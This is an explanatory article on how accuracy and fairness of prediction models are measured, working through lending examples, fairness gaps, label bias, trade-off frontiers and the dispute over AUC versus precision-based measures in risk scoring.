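# Evaluating fair prediction models: accuracy measures, fairness measures and the trade-offs between them

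## What accuracy measures and fairness measures record

A prediction model uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not yet know, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, what mark a student will get, or whether a tumour is malignant. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how such models treat different groups of people. Researchers call the characteristic that separates the groups, such as sex, race or age, the sensitive attribute. They evaluate a model that is meant to be fair by how close its predictions come to the outcomes (accuracy) and by how much the predictions, or the errors in them, differ between groups (fairness). Many measures exist for each, and two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. A claim that one model is fairer or more accurate than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure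 was used.

### A lender and two kinds of output

A lender has 1,000 applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The lender can use a model to predict a number, such as how many of the loan's 60 monthly payments an applicant will make. Statisticians call this regression. The model can instead estimate the probability that the applicant will repay in full, as a score between 0 and 1. A loan officer may read the score and decide, or the lender may approve everyone who scores above a threshold, which turns the score into a yes/no decision (classification).

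Scores and yes/no decisions both matter in practice. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) note in *Fair Regression* that practitioners often resist tools that directly recommend a yes/no decision, because such tools limit their autonomy, and that they object less to scores. When a person makes the final decision, the fairness of the scores matters as well as the fairness of decisions at any one threshold.

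The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a default loses the lender four times what a good loan earns, the lender breaks even on applicants with a 0.8 probability of repaying and should approve only those above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Surgeons who perform advanced surgery whenever the estimated probability of ovarian cancer reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

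### Measures of accuracy

For numbers, the usual measure is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. If $e_i$ is the error for applicant $i$, the predicted number of payments minus the actual number, and $n$ is the number of applicants, then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_n^2}{n}}.$$

RMSE is in the units of the outcome, here monthly payments. Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, predicted Californian house prices and got an average absolute error of 0.33 and an RMSE of 0.51 from the same predictions, because a few very expensive houses produced very large errors. RMSE doesn't record whose errors they are or their direction. A model that predicts three payments too few for everyone has the same RMSE as one that predicts three too many.

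For yes/no decisions, the measures come from counts. Suppose for the moment that the lender knows what every applicant would have done with a loan, and that its model produced these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Would repay, and approved | 648 | 35 | 683 |
| Would default | 180 | 50 | 230 |
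| Would default, and approved | 36 | 10 | 46 |

Repayment is the positive case here, and approval is the positive decision. Many credit datasets instead make default the positive case, so a "true positive" is a borrower correctly predicted to default. The base rate, the share of positive cases, is 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{true positives}+\text{true negatives}}{n} = \frac{683+184}{1000} = 0.87.$$

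Accuracy doesn't account for how easy the task was. A lender that approved everybody would be right 77% of the time, and a rule that always predicts the more common outcome scores higher the further the base rate is from one half. Accuracy also treats refusing someone who would repay as no better or worse than approving someone who would default. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) notes that the term itself causes confusion, because specialists use "accuracy" for this one formula while officials and funders use it for predictive success in general. The phrase "accuracy-fairness trade-off" uses the broad sense, and the measure behind it may be RMSE or something else.

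Two rates separate the kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual repayers whom the lender approves, 683 of 770 or 0.89. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual defaulters whom it approves, 46 of 230 or 0.20. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of applicant:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR}+(1-\text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{0.89+0.80}{2} = 0.84.$$

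Approving everybody now scores only 0.5, so researchers often prefer this measure when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Its weakness is that it weights the two success rates equally, no matter how harmful each kind of mistake is. Van Calster and colleagues object that the two rates are almost never equally important in medicine, and the same applies to lending.

Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay:

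$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false positives}} = \frac{683}{683+46} = 0.94.$$

Precision leaves out the applicants the lender refuses. The lender might reach a precision of 1 by approving only the ten safest applicants while turning away 760 people who would have repaid.

All of these figures belong to one threshold. The ROC curve shows every threshold at once: it plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it, the AUC, is also a probability. If $s_i$ is the score of a randomly chosen repayer and $s_j$ that of a randomly chosen defaulter, then

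$$\text{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j).$$

If three repayers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two defaulters have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the repayer has the higher score in five of the six repayer-defaulter pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC compares repayers with defaulters pair by pair, a change in the base rate alone does not affect it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues observe that if a hospital divided every estimated cancer probability by 100, no patient would qualify for surgery, but the AUC would not change.

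Calibration covers what AUC leaves out. A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive the score $s$, a share $s$ turn out positive:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s.$$

To check this, analysts sort people into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the observed share of positives. The expected calibration error is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by the number of people in each band. The result depends partly on how the analyst draws the bands. A simpler check compares the predicted and observed totals. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer on 894 women. The model ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied.

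Calibration does not measure how well a model tells people apart. If 77% of a lender's applicants had the predicted outcome, a model that gave every applicant a score of 0.77 would be perfectly calibrated over the whole pool, but its scores would not distinguish one applicant from another.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Liu and colleagues compared two standard models on data about the acceptability of cars. The decision tree beat the random forest on accuracy, 0.917 to 0.904. But the forest did much better on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, scoring 0.34 to the tree's 3.00 (lower is better). The tree is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only the label, and the forest is better for someone who will act on the probabilities.

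### Measures of fairness

A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a chosen quantity, with zero meaning parity. Fairness definitions differ in which quantity they compare.

Demographic parity holds when the predictions have the same distribution in every group. For yes/no decisions it comes down to equal approval rates, and the gap is

$$\left|P(\text{approve} \mid A) - P(\text{approve} \mid B)\right| = |0.76-0.45| = 0.31.$$

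When predictions are numbers or scores, the definition that Agarwal and colleagues use requires that, for every value $z$, the same share of each group has a prediction above $z$. Any common threshold then produces equal approval rates. To summarize the departure from this ideal in one number, analysts use a distance between two distributions, such as the KS or Wasserstein distance.

The same decisions can yield quite different gaps, depending on the calculation. Some analysts divide the approval rates instead of subtracting them. The four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, uses this ratio and requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender's ratio is 59%. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, compares each group's rate with the overall rate and reports the largest relative deviation, which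 is 0.38 for the lender. Readers therefore cannot compare the gaps in two papers without checking how each was calculated.

Defrance and colleagues also distinguish gaps in scores from gaps in decisions. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, while everyone in group B scores 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, so the gap in average scores is zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender approves half of group A and nobody from group B.

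Equalized odds holds when the true and false positive rates are the same in every group. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) contains a common formula for the gap, which adds the two differences:

$$|\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B| + |\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B| = |0.90-0.70| + |0.20-0.20| = 0.20.$$

An applicant who would repay has a 30% chance of refusal in group B and a 10% chance in group A. Equal opportunity is looser than equalized odds because it compares only true positive rates. Demographic parity and equalized odds generally conflict when base rates differ, as they do here.

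The group error gap is the difference in prediction error between groups. If the RMSE is 3 payments in group A and 6 in group B, the gap is 3 payments. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) uses mean squared errors instead, which makes the gap in this example 36 − 9 = 27.

A model can have a small error gap between groups and still predict poorly. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (2021) shows that if outcomes have the same average and variance in both groups, a model that predicts one constant for everybody has no error gap. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to cap the error in each group at a fixed level, a criterion they call bounded group loss, because strict equality can force a model to do worse for everyone else to match the group that is hardest to predict. If a group's error stays above the cap, that suggests the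 lender needs more data about that group or more informative features.

Calibration by group applies the calibration formula to each group separately:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

If 80% of group A applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, but only 60% of group B applicants with that score do, a lender that reads the score as the same probability of repayment for both groups will overestimate how likely those group B applicants are to repay. A calibration check on all applicants together can miss this, particularly when group B is small.

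### Which gaps depend on recorded outcomes

The lender needs only its own decisions and each applicant's group to compute the demographic parity gap. It also needs the outcomes to compute equalized odds, the group error gap and calibration by group. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that criteria such as equal opportunity and equal calibration require the true outcome for everyone, including the people who got a negative prediction.

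Lenders usually see repayment only for the people they lent money to, a problem researchers call selective labels. Suppose the lender in the example computes true positive rates from its approved applicants. Every repayer in that set was approved, so the rate is 1 in both groups and the gap is zero, although the real gap is 0.20. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem for three outcome-based criteria. It leaves out demographic parity because a lender can estimate that directly. A second model could fill in the missing outcomes from the applicants' characteristics, but the estimated gap would then depend on how good that model is.

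Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Label bias is systematic error in the records that differs between groups. Suppose the lender did lend to everyone during a trial period, but a payment processor popular in group B posted payments late, so the records list 15 of that group's 50 repayers as defaulters. A model trained on those records learns to refuse people like them. If it refuses exactly those 15, it approves all 35 recorded repayers in group B, and its measured true positive rate is 1.0 there against 0.9 in group A. The model then appears to favour group B, although it refuses that group's actual repayers three times as often as group A's. The demographic parity gap is still 0.31, because it is calculated without the recorded outcomes.

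*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) documents the same problem, under the name "biased ruler effect", in models that outline regions in images. The experimenters corrupted the reference outlines for one group, then measured the gap between groups against both the corrupted and the clean outlines. The two results differed on every dataset, and where the corruption enlarged the outlines, the gap against the corrupted outlines overstated the true gap. A developer who closed the gap measured against corrupted outlines could therefore have made the true one worse.

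Demographic parity is not the safer choice in general, because it ignores outcomes and so cannot show whether a lender chose well. A lender can satisfy it by approving both groups at the same rate while picking carefully in group A and at random in group B, and group B then builds up a record of defaults. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) suggest using demographic parity where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain, as in credit and employment, and the true positive rate gap where the records are reasonably accurate and missed cases do the most harm, as in healthcare.

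### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Return to the predicted number of payments, with an RMSE of 3 for the 900 people in group A and 6 for the 100 in group B. Squared errors average in proportion to group size, so the overall RMSE is

$$\sqrt{\frac{900\times 3^2 + 100\times 6^2}{1000}} = \sqrt{11.7} \approx 3.4.$$

The overall RMSE is close to group A's and gives almost no information about group B's. It can even improve while the gap between the groups grows. If a new version of the model lowers group A's RMSE to 2.7 and raises group B's to 7, the overall RMSE falls slightly, from 3.42 to 3.39, but the gap grows from 3 payments to 4.3. Anyone who looks only at the overall RMSE will adopt the new version.

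The gap in RMSE between the groups is an equally poor guide on its own. A model with an RMSE of 6 in both groups has a gap of zero, but it doubles the error in group A without reducing the error in group B.

### The trade-off frontier

Accuracy and fairness each need their own number, so a comparison of models has at least two columns. The table below compares the base model, which the lender trained without any fairness requirement, with five hypothetical alternatives.

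| Model | RMSE, group A | RMSE, group B | Overall RMSE | Group error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.42 | 3.0 |
| Model 1 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.51 | 1.7 |
| Model 2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.89 | 0.8 |
| Model 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 0.0 |
| Model 4 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 4.16 | 2.1 |
| Model 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 0.0 |

Model 4 is a worse choice than Model 1, which has both a lower overall error and a smaller gap. Model 5 is worse than Model 3, which has the same gap and a lower error. The remaining four form the trade-off frontier, which economists call a Pareto frontier. This is the set of models for which accuracy cannot rise without a larger fairness gap. Moving from the base model to Model 1 lowers overall accuracy slightly and removes almost half the gap, while the last step, to Model 3, lowers accuracy considerably more and reduces the gap by less. Which of the four is best depends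 on how much weight the lender or the law places on each group's errors.

Fallah and colleagues express that choice as a weight. If 90% of people belong to one group, a natural weight on that group's squared error is 0.9, which reproduces the overall average and makes the base model best. A planner who wants the smaller group's error to count for more might give each group a weight of 0.5, which makes Model 2 best, narrowly ahead of Model 1.

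Their definition of a better model is stricter than the one implied by the usual chart of overall error against gap. One model dominates another only if it has no higher error in either group and no larger gap, and improves on at least one of the three. Suppose the lender finds a model with an RMSE of 3.1 in group A and 5.0 in group B. Its overall RMSE is 3.34 and its gap is 1.9, so it beats the base model on both axes of the chart. It does not dominate the base model, though, because group A's error has risen from 3.0 to 3.1. Whether that small loss to the larger group should count against the model is a question of values.

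The trade-off has practical causes. US credit law, as lawyers commonly read it, does not allow separate models for different races or sexes, so one model must serve groups in which the link between an applicant's characteristics and default may differ. Credit scores are also noisier for historically underserved groups. A lender would need the complete distribution of characteristics and outcomes to compute the true frontier exactly. With a finite sample it can only approximate the frontier, and Fallah and colleagues prove that the loss from approximating can fall mostly on one group even when the overall loss is small.

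### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these trade-offs rest on several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Mathematical results establish what any model can or cannot achieve under stated assumptions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, only random selection satisfies both criteria. A proof cannot show, however, that its assumptions fit a particular lender's data. Experiments on data with a known bias can show whether a method corrects that bias, because the method can be tested against cleaner data. Ceccon and colleagues created such data by changing favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group in the training records but not in the test records. Defrance and colleagues used a real dataset of 856 school students that includes both people's guesses about the students'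 results and the actual results. These findings apply to the kind of bias in the experiment, which may differ from the kind in a lender's files.

Comparisons on public datasets, such as the US census tasks in ABCFair with up to 3.2 million people, show which method scores better on those data. They usually treat the recorded outcomes as the truth, so a method that removes a bias present in the records can score lower on accuracy even though its predictions have improved. Re-analyses repeat such comparisons with different data preparation, tuning or random splits, and can show how much a ranking depended on the original choices. Only studies of real decisions can show whether people fared better once an institution used a model. Baker and colleagues cite one on Wisconsin's public schools, where the model predicted students' outcomes well but the interventions based on it were ineffective.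 Such studies cover one institution at a time, and they also seldom show what would have happened to the people it turned away.

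## Why class imbalance leaves AUC unchanged, and what AUC does not show

Many outcomes that institutions want to predict are rare. Most borrowers repay, and most people who leave prison commit no violent offence in the next few years. Researchers call a base rate far from one half "class imbalance". Because class imbalance inflates plain accuracy, many researchers report AUC instead. Others warn that AUC makes weak models look strong on the same data. Both positions have some merit, because a change in the base rate alone does not change AUC. This is useful for some questions, but for others it means AUC omits what matters most.

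### How the class ratio cancels

Suppose the lender now treats default as the positive case and flags the applicants who look likely to default. Let $P$ be the number of defaulters among the applicants and $N$ the number of repayers, and let $TP$ and $FP$ be the numbers of each that the lender flags. The two axes of the ROC curve are

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{P}, \qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{N}.$$

Only defaulters enter the true positive rate, and only repayers enter the false positive rate. If ten times as many repayers apply, and they resemble the earlier ones, the lender also flags ten times as many of them by mistake:

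$$\frac{10\,FP}{10\,N}=\frac{FP}{N}.$$

The true positive rate does not change either, since repayers are not used to calculate it. The same cancellation happens at every threshold, so the ROC curve and the area under it stay the same. This agrees with the pairwise definition of AUC, which does not depend on the number of cases in each class.

Precision behaves differently because it mixes the two classes. With base rate $\pi$,

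$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The table shows one threshold, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, for 10,000 applicants at two base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 5,000 | 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| Repayers | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Repayers flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Point on the ROC curve (FPR, TPR) | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.8) |
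| Precision | 89% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |

The ROC point is the same in both columns, but the share of flagged applicants who default falls from nine in ten at the higher base rate to fewer than one in ten at the lower one. Accuracy rises slightly. At the 1% base rate, the lender could raise accuracy further, to 99%, by never flagging anyone. That rule gives every applicant the same score, so every defaulter ties with every repayer. Each tie counts as half a success, so the rule's AUC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

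### AUC and AUPRC

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. Because precision depends on the base rate, AUPRC does too. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) compared AUC and AUPRC by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew the scores of negative cases from a bell curve centred at 0, and those of positive cases from a bell curve of the same width centred at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, to represent a weak, a middling and a good model. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive, and they repeated each combination of model and class ratio 1,000 times.

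The median AUC of each model was the same at all three ratios. For bell curves like these, AUC should be about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86 at any ratio. AUPRC fell steeply as positives became rarer, although the scores within each class came from the same curves throughout. Random scores get an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so this baseline also fell, from 0.5 to 0.01. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling the range above it. None of these made AUPRC comparable across ratios, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each model's curve. AUPRC values from datasets with different base rates therefore do not show which model ranks better. Comparing models on a single dataset is legitimate, and the remaining question is which kind of improvement raises each measure most.

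McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, answered that with two theorems. The first writes both measures as averages over thresholds $t$ set at the scores of the positive cases. If $F(t)$ is the share of all cases that score above $t$, then

$$\text{AUC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

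AUC averages the false positive rate directly, while AUPRC first divides it by the share of cases above the threshold. This division multiplies the rate by 100 at a threshold that only 1% of cases exceed, but by 2 at a threshold that half of them exceed. AUPRC therefore gives far more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

The second theorem is about what the paper calls mistakes, where a negative case is ranked immediately above a positive one. Swapping the two corrects the mistake. Each correction raises AUC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. Suppose eight applicants, three of them defaulters (+), are ranked from highest score to lowest. AUPRC here is the average of the precision at each defaulter's position.

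| Ranking | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| − + + − − + − − | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| + − + − − + − − (mistake at the top corrected) | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| − + + − + − − − (lower mistake corrected) | 0.73 | 0.59 |

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on how the model will be used, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUC when nobody yet knows where a model will operate or how serious its errors will be, because there is then no reason to value one correction to the ranking over another. They also recommend it for screening, where the serious error is a missed cancer. Missed cancers have low scores, and AUPRC gives the least weight to that end of the ranking. AUPRC suits a chemist who can test only the most promising molecules. When the data contain several groups, though, it risks favouring improvements for the group with the higher base rate.

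The opposite advice, that class imbalance is itself a reason to use AUPRC, is widespread. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million preprints with the help of a language model and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and 135 of the other 257 cited no paper that made the claim. The source credited most often, 144 times, was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative under imbalance but do not say that the area under it is the better summary. The counts are approximate because an automated search will miss some papers and misread others, but the share of missing or mistaken citations is too large to be explained by such errors. The claim could still be correct despite its poor citations, and there is a serious argument for it.

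### The case for precision and the top of the ranking

Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of a model when the classes are very unequal in size, because a large increase in the number of false positives may barely change the false positive rate. With 9,900 repayers and 100 defaulters, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.01 to 0.02 is a tiny step along the ROC curve's horizontal axis, but it adds 99 false positives, about as many as there are defaulters.

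Saito and Rehmsmeier made this point more clearly in 2015 with pairs of simulated models that have the same AUC. Richardson and colleagues reused their design. In Model X, scores for positive cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and scores for negative cases cluster near 0. In Model Y, scores for negative cases are spread evenly, and scores for positive cases cluster near 1. The figures below follow from these distributions.

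| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Defaulters caught when the lender flags 1% of repayers | 32% | 4% |
| Precision at that threshold, base rate 1% | 24% | 4% |
| Partial AUC, up to a false positive rate of 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

A lender that can investigate only a few applicants should prefer Model X, which is better at the top of the ranking. Model Y is better lower down, where it finds the last few defaulters with fewer false alarms. These advantages cancel out, so the two models have the same AUC. Comparing AUCs can mislead whenever two ROC curves cross like this.

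Papers from 2026 still report such gaps. Liu and colleagues trained a random forest on a bank's marketing records and got an AUC of 0.916 but an AUPRC of 0.586. They attribute the strong scores partly to the large number of true negatives, but this does not explain the AUC, because discarding most of the negatives at random would leave its expected value unchanged. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because random scores get an AUC of 0.5 but an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

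Clinical data strengthen this complaint. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) used records of 17,018 hospital patients with COVID-19 to predict who would need kidney replacement therapy. Of these patients, 9.5% needed it. The AUC was 0.927, but only 53% of the patients whom the model marked as positive needed the therapy, and the model found only 36% of those who did. A lower threshold would find more of them but also raise more false alarms, so the 36% depends partly on the threshold. Still, a hospital that knew only the AUC would not have known either figure.

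The strongest version of the argument comes from criminal justice, where a false alarm can put someone in jail. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examines tools that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. He starts from the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 8 in the lender's example. For a flag to be right with probability at least $\alpha$, Bayes' rule requires

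$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Rearrest for violence before trial typically has a base rate of 2% to 5%. At 3%, a tool's likelihood ratio (its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate) must be at least 32 for its flags to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach 2 to 6. For COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, he calculated a ratio of 4.3 directly from public records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. The base rate there was 17.3%, and 47% of the flags were right. With the same ratio at a base rate of 3%, 12% of flags would be right.

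A stricter cutoff would raise the ratio, but Pollanen notes that for tools with AUCs around 0.65 it would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to offend. In his rough comparison, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a precision of about 70% at a base rate of 50%, 25% at 10%, and 10% at 3%. A judge who is told only the AUC cannot know which of these applies. An earlier German-language study of reoffending predictions, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), similarly found that AUC could diverge unacceptably from precision among the highest-ranked people, a measure it describes as closer to how judges decide.

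AUC still doesn't change with the base rate, but people who act on flags need a measure that does. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, go further and propose the Matthews coefficient as the standard measure. It is the correlation between predicted and actual labels, from −1 to 1, and is high only when the model does well on both classes and its positive and negative predictions are both usually right. At the lender's threshold, it falls from 0.70 to 0.23 as the base rate drops from 50% to 1%. Because it depends on the base rate, it is a reasonable summary of one threshold in one population but a poor way to compare results from populations with different base rates.

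Richardson and colleagues answer the complaint about the top of the ranking with partial AUC, which measures the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 0.1, and rescales the result so that random scores still get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Partial AUC separates Model X from Model Y, as the last row of the table shows. Class imbalance still leaves it unchanged, because the part of the curve it uses does not move with the class ratio. In Richardson and colleagues' test on real data about which parts of an antibody bind to its target, a specialised model beat a simple baseline by only 0.02 on full AUC (0.89 against 0.87), but by 0.07 on partial AUC.

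Someone still has to choose the limit, and the right limit depends on the base rate and on how many cases the user can handle. One example in the same paper is a scientist who can test only 100 of 100,000 candidate antibodies. A limit of 0.1 includes thresholds that would produce nearly 10,000 false positives, about a hundred times the number of antibodies the scientist can test. Partial AUC narrows the range of thresholds, but it does not measure what share of the 100 tested antibodies will work. To predict that share, the scientist needs to estimate precision at the base rate of the actual candidates.

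### What "robust" can mean

Researchers who call AUC robust to class imbalance may mean that its expected value stays the same, that estimates of it stay equally certain, or that it stays equally useful for a decision. The derivation shows only that the expected value stays the same, and only when the distribution of scores within each class does not change.

Richardson and colleagues showed how that condition can fail. On the antibody data, adding or removing negative cases at random left AUC unchanged. Adding only negatives with very low scores raised AUC without any improvement in the model, while AUPRC stayed the same. This can also happen by accident. Suppose a lender's model has an AUC of 0.8, and a marketing campaign then brings in nine new repayers for every existing one, all with spotless records and scores below every defaulter's. The new AUC is (0.8 + 9 × 1)/10 = 0.98, but the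 model separates the original applicants no better than before. AUC may therefore differ between two populations because one is easier to rank.

The condition also assumes a fixed model. A developer who retrains on data with a different class ratio gets a new model, which may rank people differently, for instance because it learned from too few defaulters. Baker and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation study by Thölke and colleagues in which AUC was the same across class ratios for all but one type of classifier, for which it was lower under imbalance. Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by duplicating rare cases or dropping common ones before training. Ventura and colleagues tried several such methods on the COVID-19 data, with little change in the results.

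Certainty is a separate matter. A test set is a sample, and an AUC calculated from it varies from one sample to the next. Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for its standard error in 1982. With an AUC of $A$, $n_1$ positive cases and $n_0$ negative cases,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

where $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. For an AUC of 0.8 it gives:

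| Positive cases | Negative cases | Base rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.014 |
| 10 | 990 | 1% | 0.085 |
| 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| 500 | 49,500 | 1% | 0.012 |

With 1,000 cases and equal classes, a 95% interval for the AUC runs from about 0.77 to 0.83. With only 10 positives among the 1,000, it runs from about 0.63 to 0.97, a range that includes both poor and excellent models. Having a hundred times as many negatives barely narrows this interval, while a sample with 500 positives at the same 1% base rate gives a narrower interval than the balanced sample. The estimate is uncertain because there are few positives, and imbalance matters because it reduces their number in a sample of a given size. The problem is worse in a fairness evaluation, which divides those positives among groups.

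A model's usefulness for a given decision depends on its calibration as well as its precision. AUC uses only the order of the scores, so a change in the base rate can make every score wrong as a probability without changing the AUC. Suppose the lender trained its model on a balanced sample, half defaulters and half repayers, and the model is calibrated there. In that sample, an applicant with a score of 0.8 has odds of default of 4 to 1. If only 1% of real applicants default, and each class otherwise looks the same, the AUC stays the same. But Bayes' rule multiplies the applicant's odds by 1/99, so the actual chance of default is about 4%. The lender breaks even at a 20% chance of default, so it should lend to this person, but it would refuse if it relied on the score.

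The lender can correct every score by multiplying its odds by 1/99, and it will make better decisions with the corrected scores. But rescaling the scores does not improve the ranking. Pollanen proves that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the likelihood ratio at every corresponding threshold unchanged, because the same people score above it.

In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to a form of accuracy averaged over many possible class ratios. This gives some support for using AUC when the future base rate is unknown. However, the model's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets, so AUC may weight the ratios differently for two models evaluated on the same data. Flores and colleagues prefer to ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible base rates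 and average performance over that range, with the costs of each type of error stated.

They show why calibration matters with scores that predict death in intensive care. The scores had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted probabilities were badly off for African American patients and almost correct for white patients. The public sample contained too few deaths among African American patients to generalise from, so the example shows only that AUC and calibration can favour different groups.

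### The dispute over AUC in risk scoring

These distinctions help clarify a public disagreement about using AUC in high-stakes decisions. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argued that agencies in criminal justice, child welfare and education rely on AUC in ways that are often invalid. Their main case is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether federal prisoners will reoffend. Its risk categories affect access to some prison resources and to credits towards earlier release.

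The department's 2019 report on PATTERN made AUC the primary measure of predictive validity. It called the tool 15% more predictive than others because its AUCs were about 15% higher than their average. That percentage means little because it depends on the baseline. An AUC of 0.78 is 15% higher than one of 0.68, but its margin above 0.5, the AUC of random scores, is 56% larger. The other tools' AUCs also came from different populations, which may have been harder or easier to rank.

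Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object to AUC itself, partly because a model with a higher AUC can have lower accuracy. They construct two rankings of ten cases and give each its best threshold. One has an AUC of 0.88 and 80% accuracy, and the other has an AUC of 0.84 and 90% accuracy. They also object that AUC is noisy when the classes are imbalanced. Using a formula that treats every pattern of errors as equally likely, they calculate that a model with a 10% error rate has an expected AUC of 0.90 when the classes are equal in size and 0.50 when nine cases in ten are negative.

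They also object that AUC leaves out the choice of threshold, which is a decision about how to weigh different errors. The Department of Justice has changed PATTERN's thresholds several times, partly to reduce racial disparities between risk categories. Such a change can move people into a different category without changing the AUC.

Baker and colleagues replied in 2024 that most of these problems come from relying on a single measure and would arise with any other single measure. They reject accuracy as the standard because it is distorted by the base rate and treats all errors alike. They are right about this, and the calculation with the 10% error rate supports them. When one case in ten is positive, a rule that never flags anyone also has a 10% error rate, but its AUC is 0.5. The two expected AUCs differ because the same error rate represents much weaker performance under imbalance.

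They concede that confidence intervals widen when the classes are unequal, but they count it as an advantage of AUC that its interval has a formula, which they say accuracy lacks. But accuracy is a simple proportion, so it has one too. If the test cases are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ for an accuracy of $a$ on $n$ cases. The widening of AUC's interval is still a limitation for tools that predict rare events, whatever measure AUC is compared with. Agencies should therefore report the interval, but they need not give up AUC.

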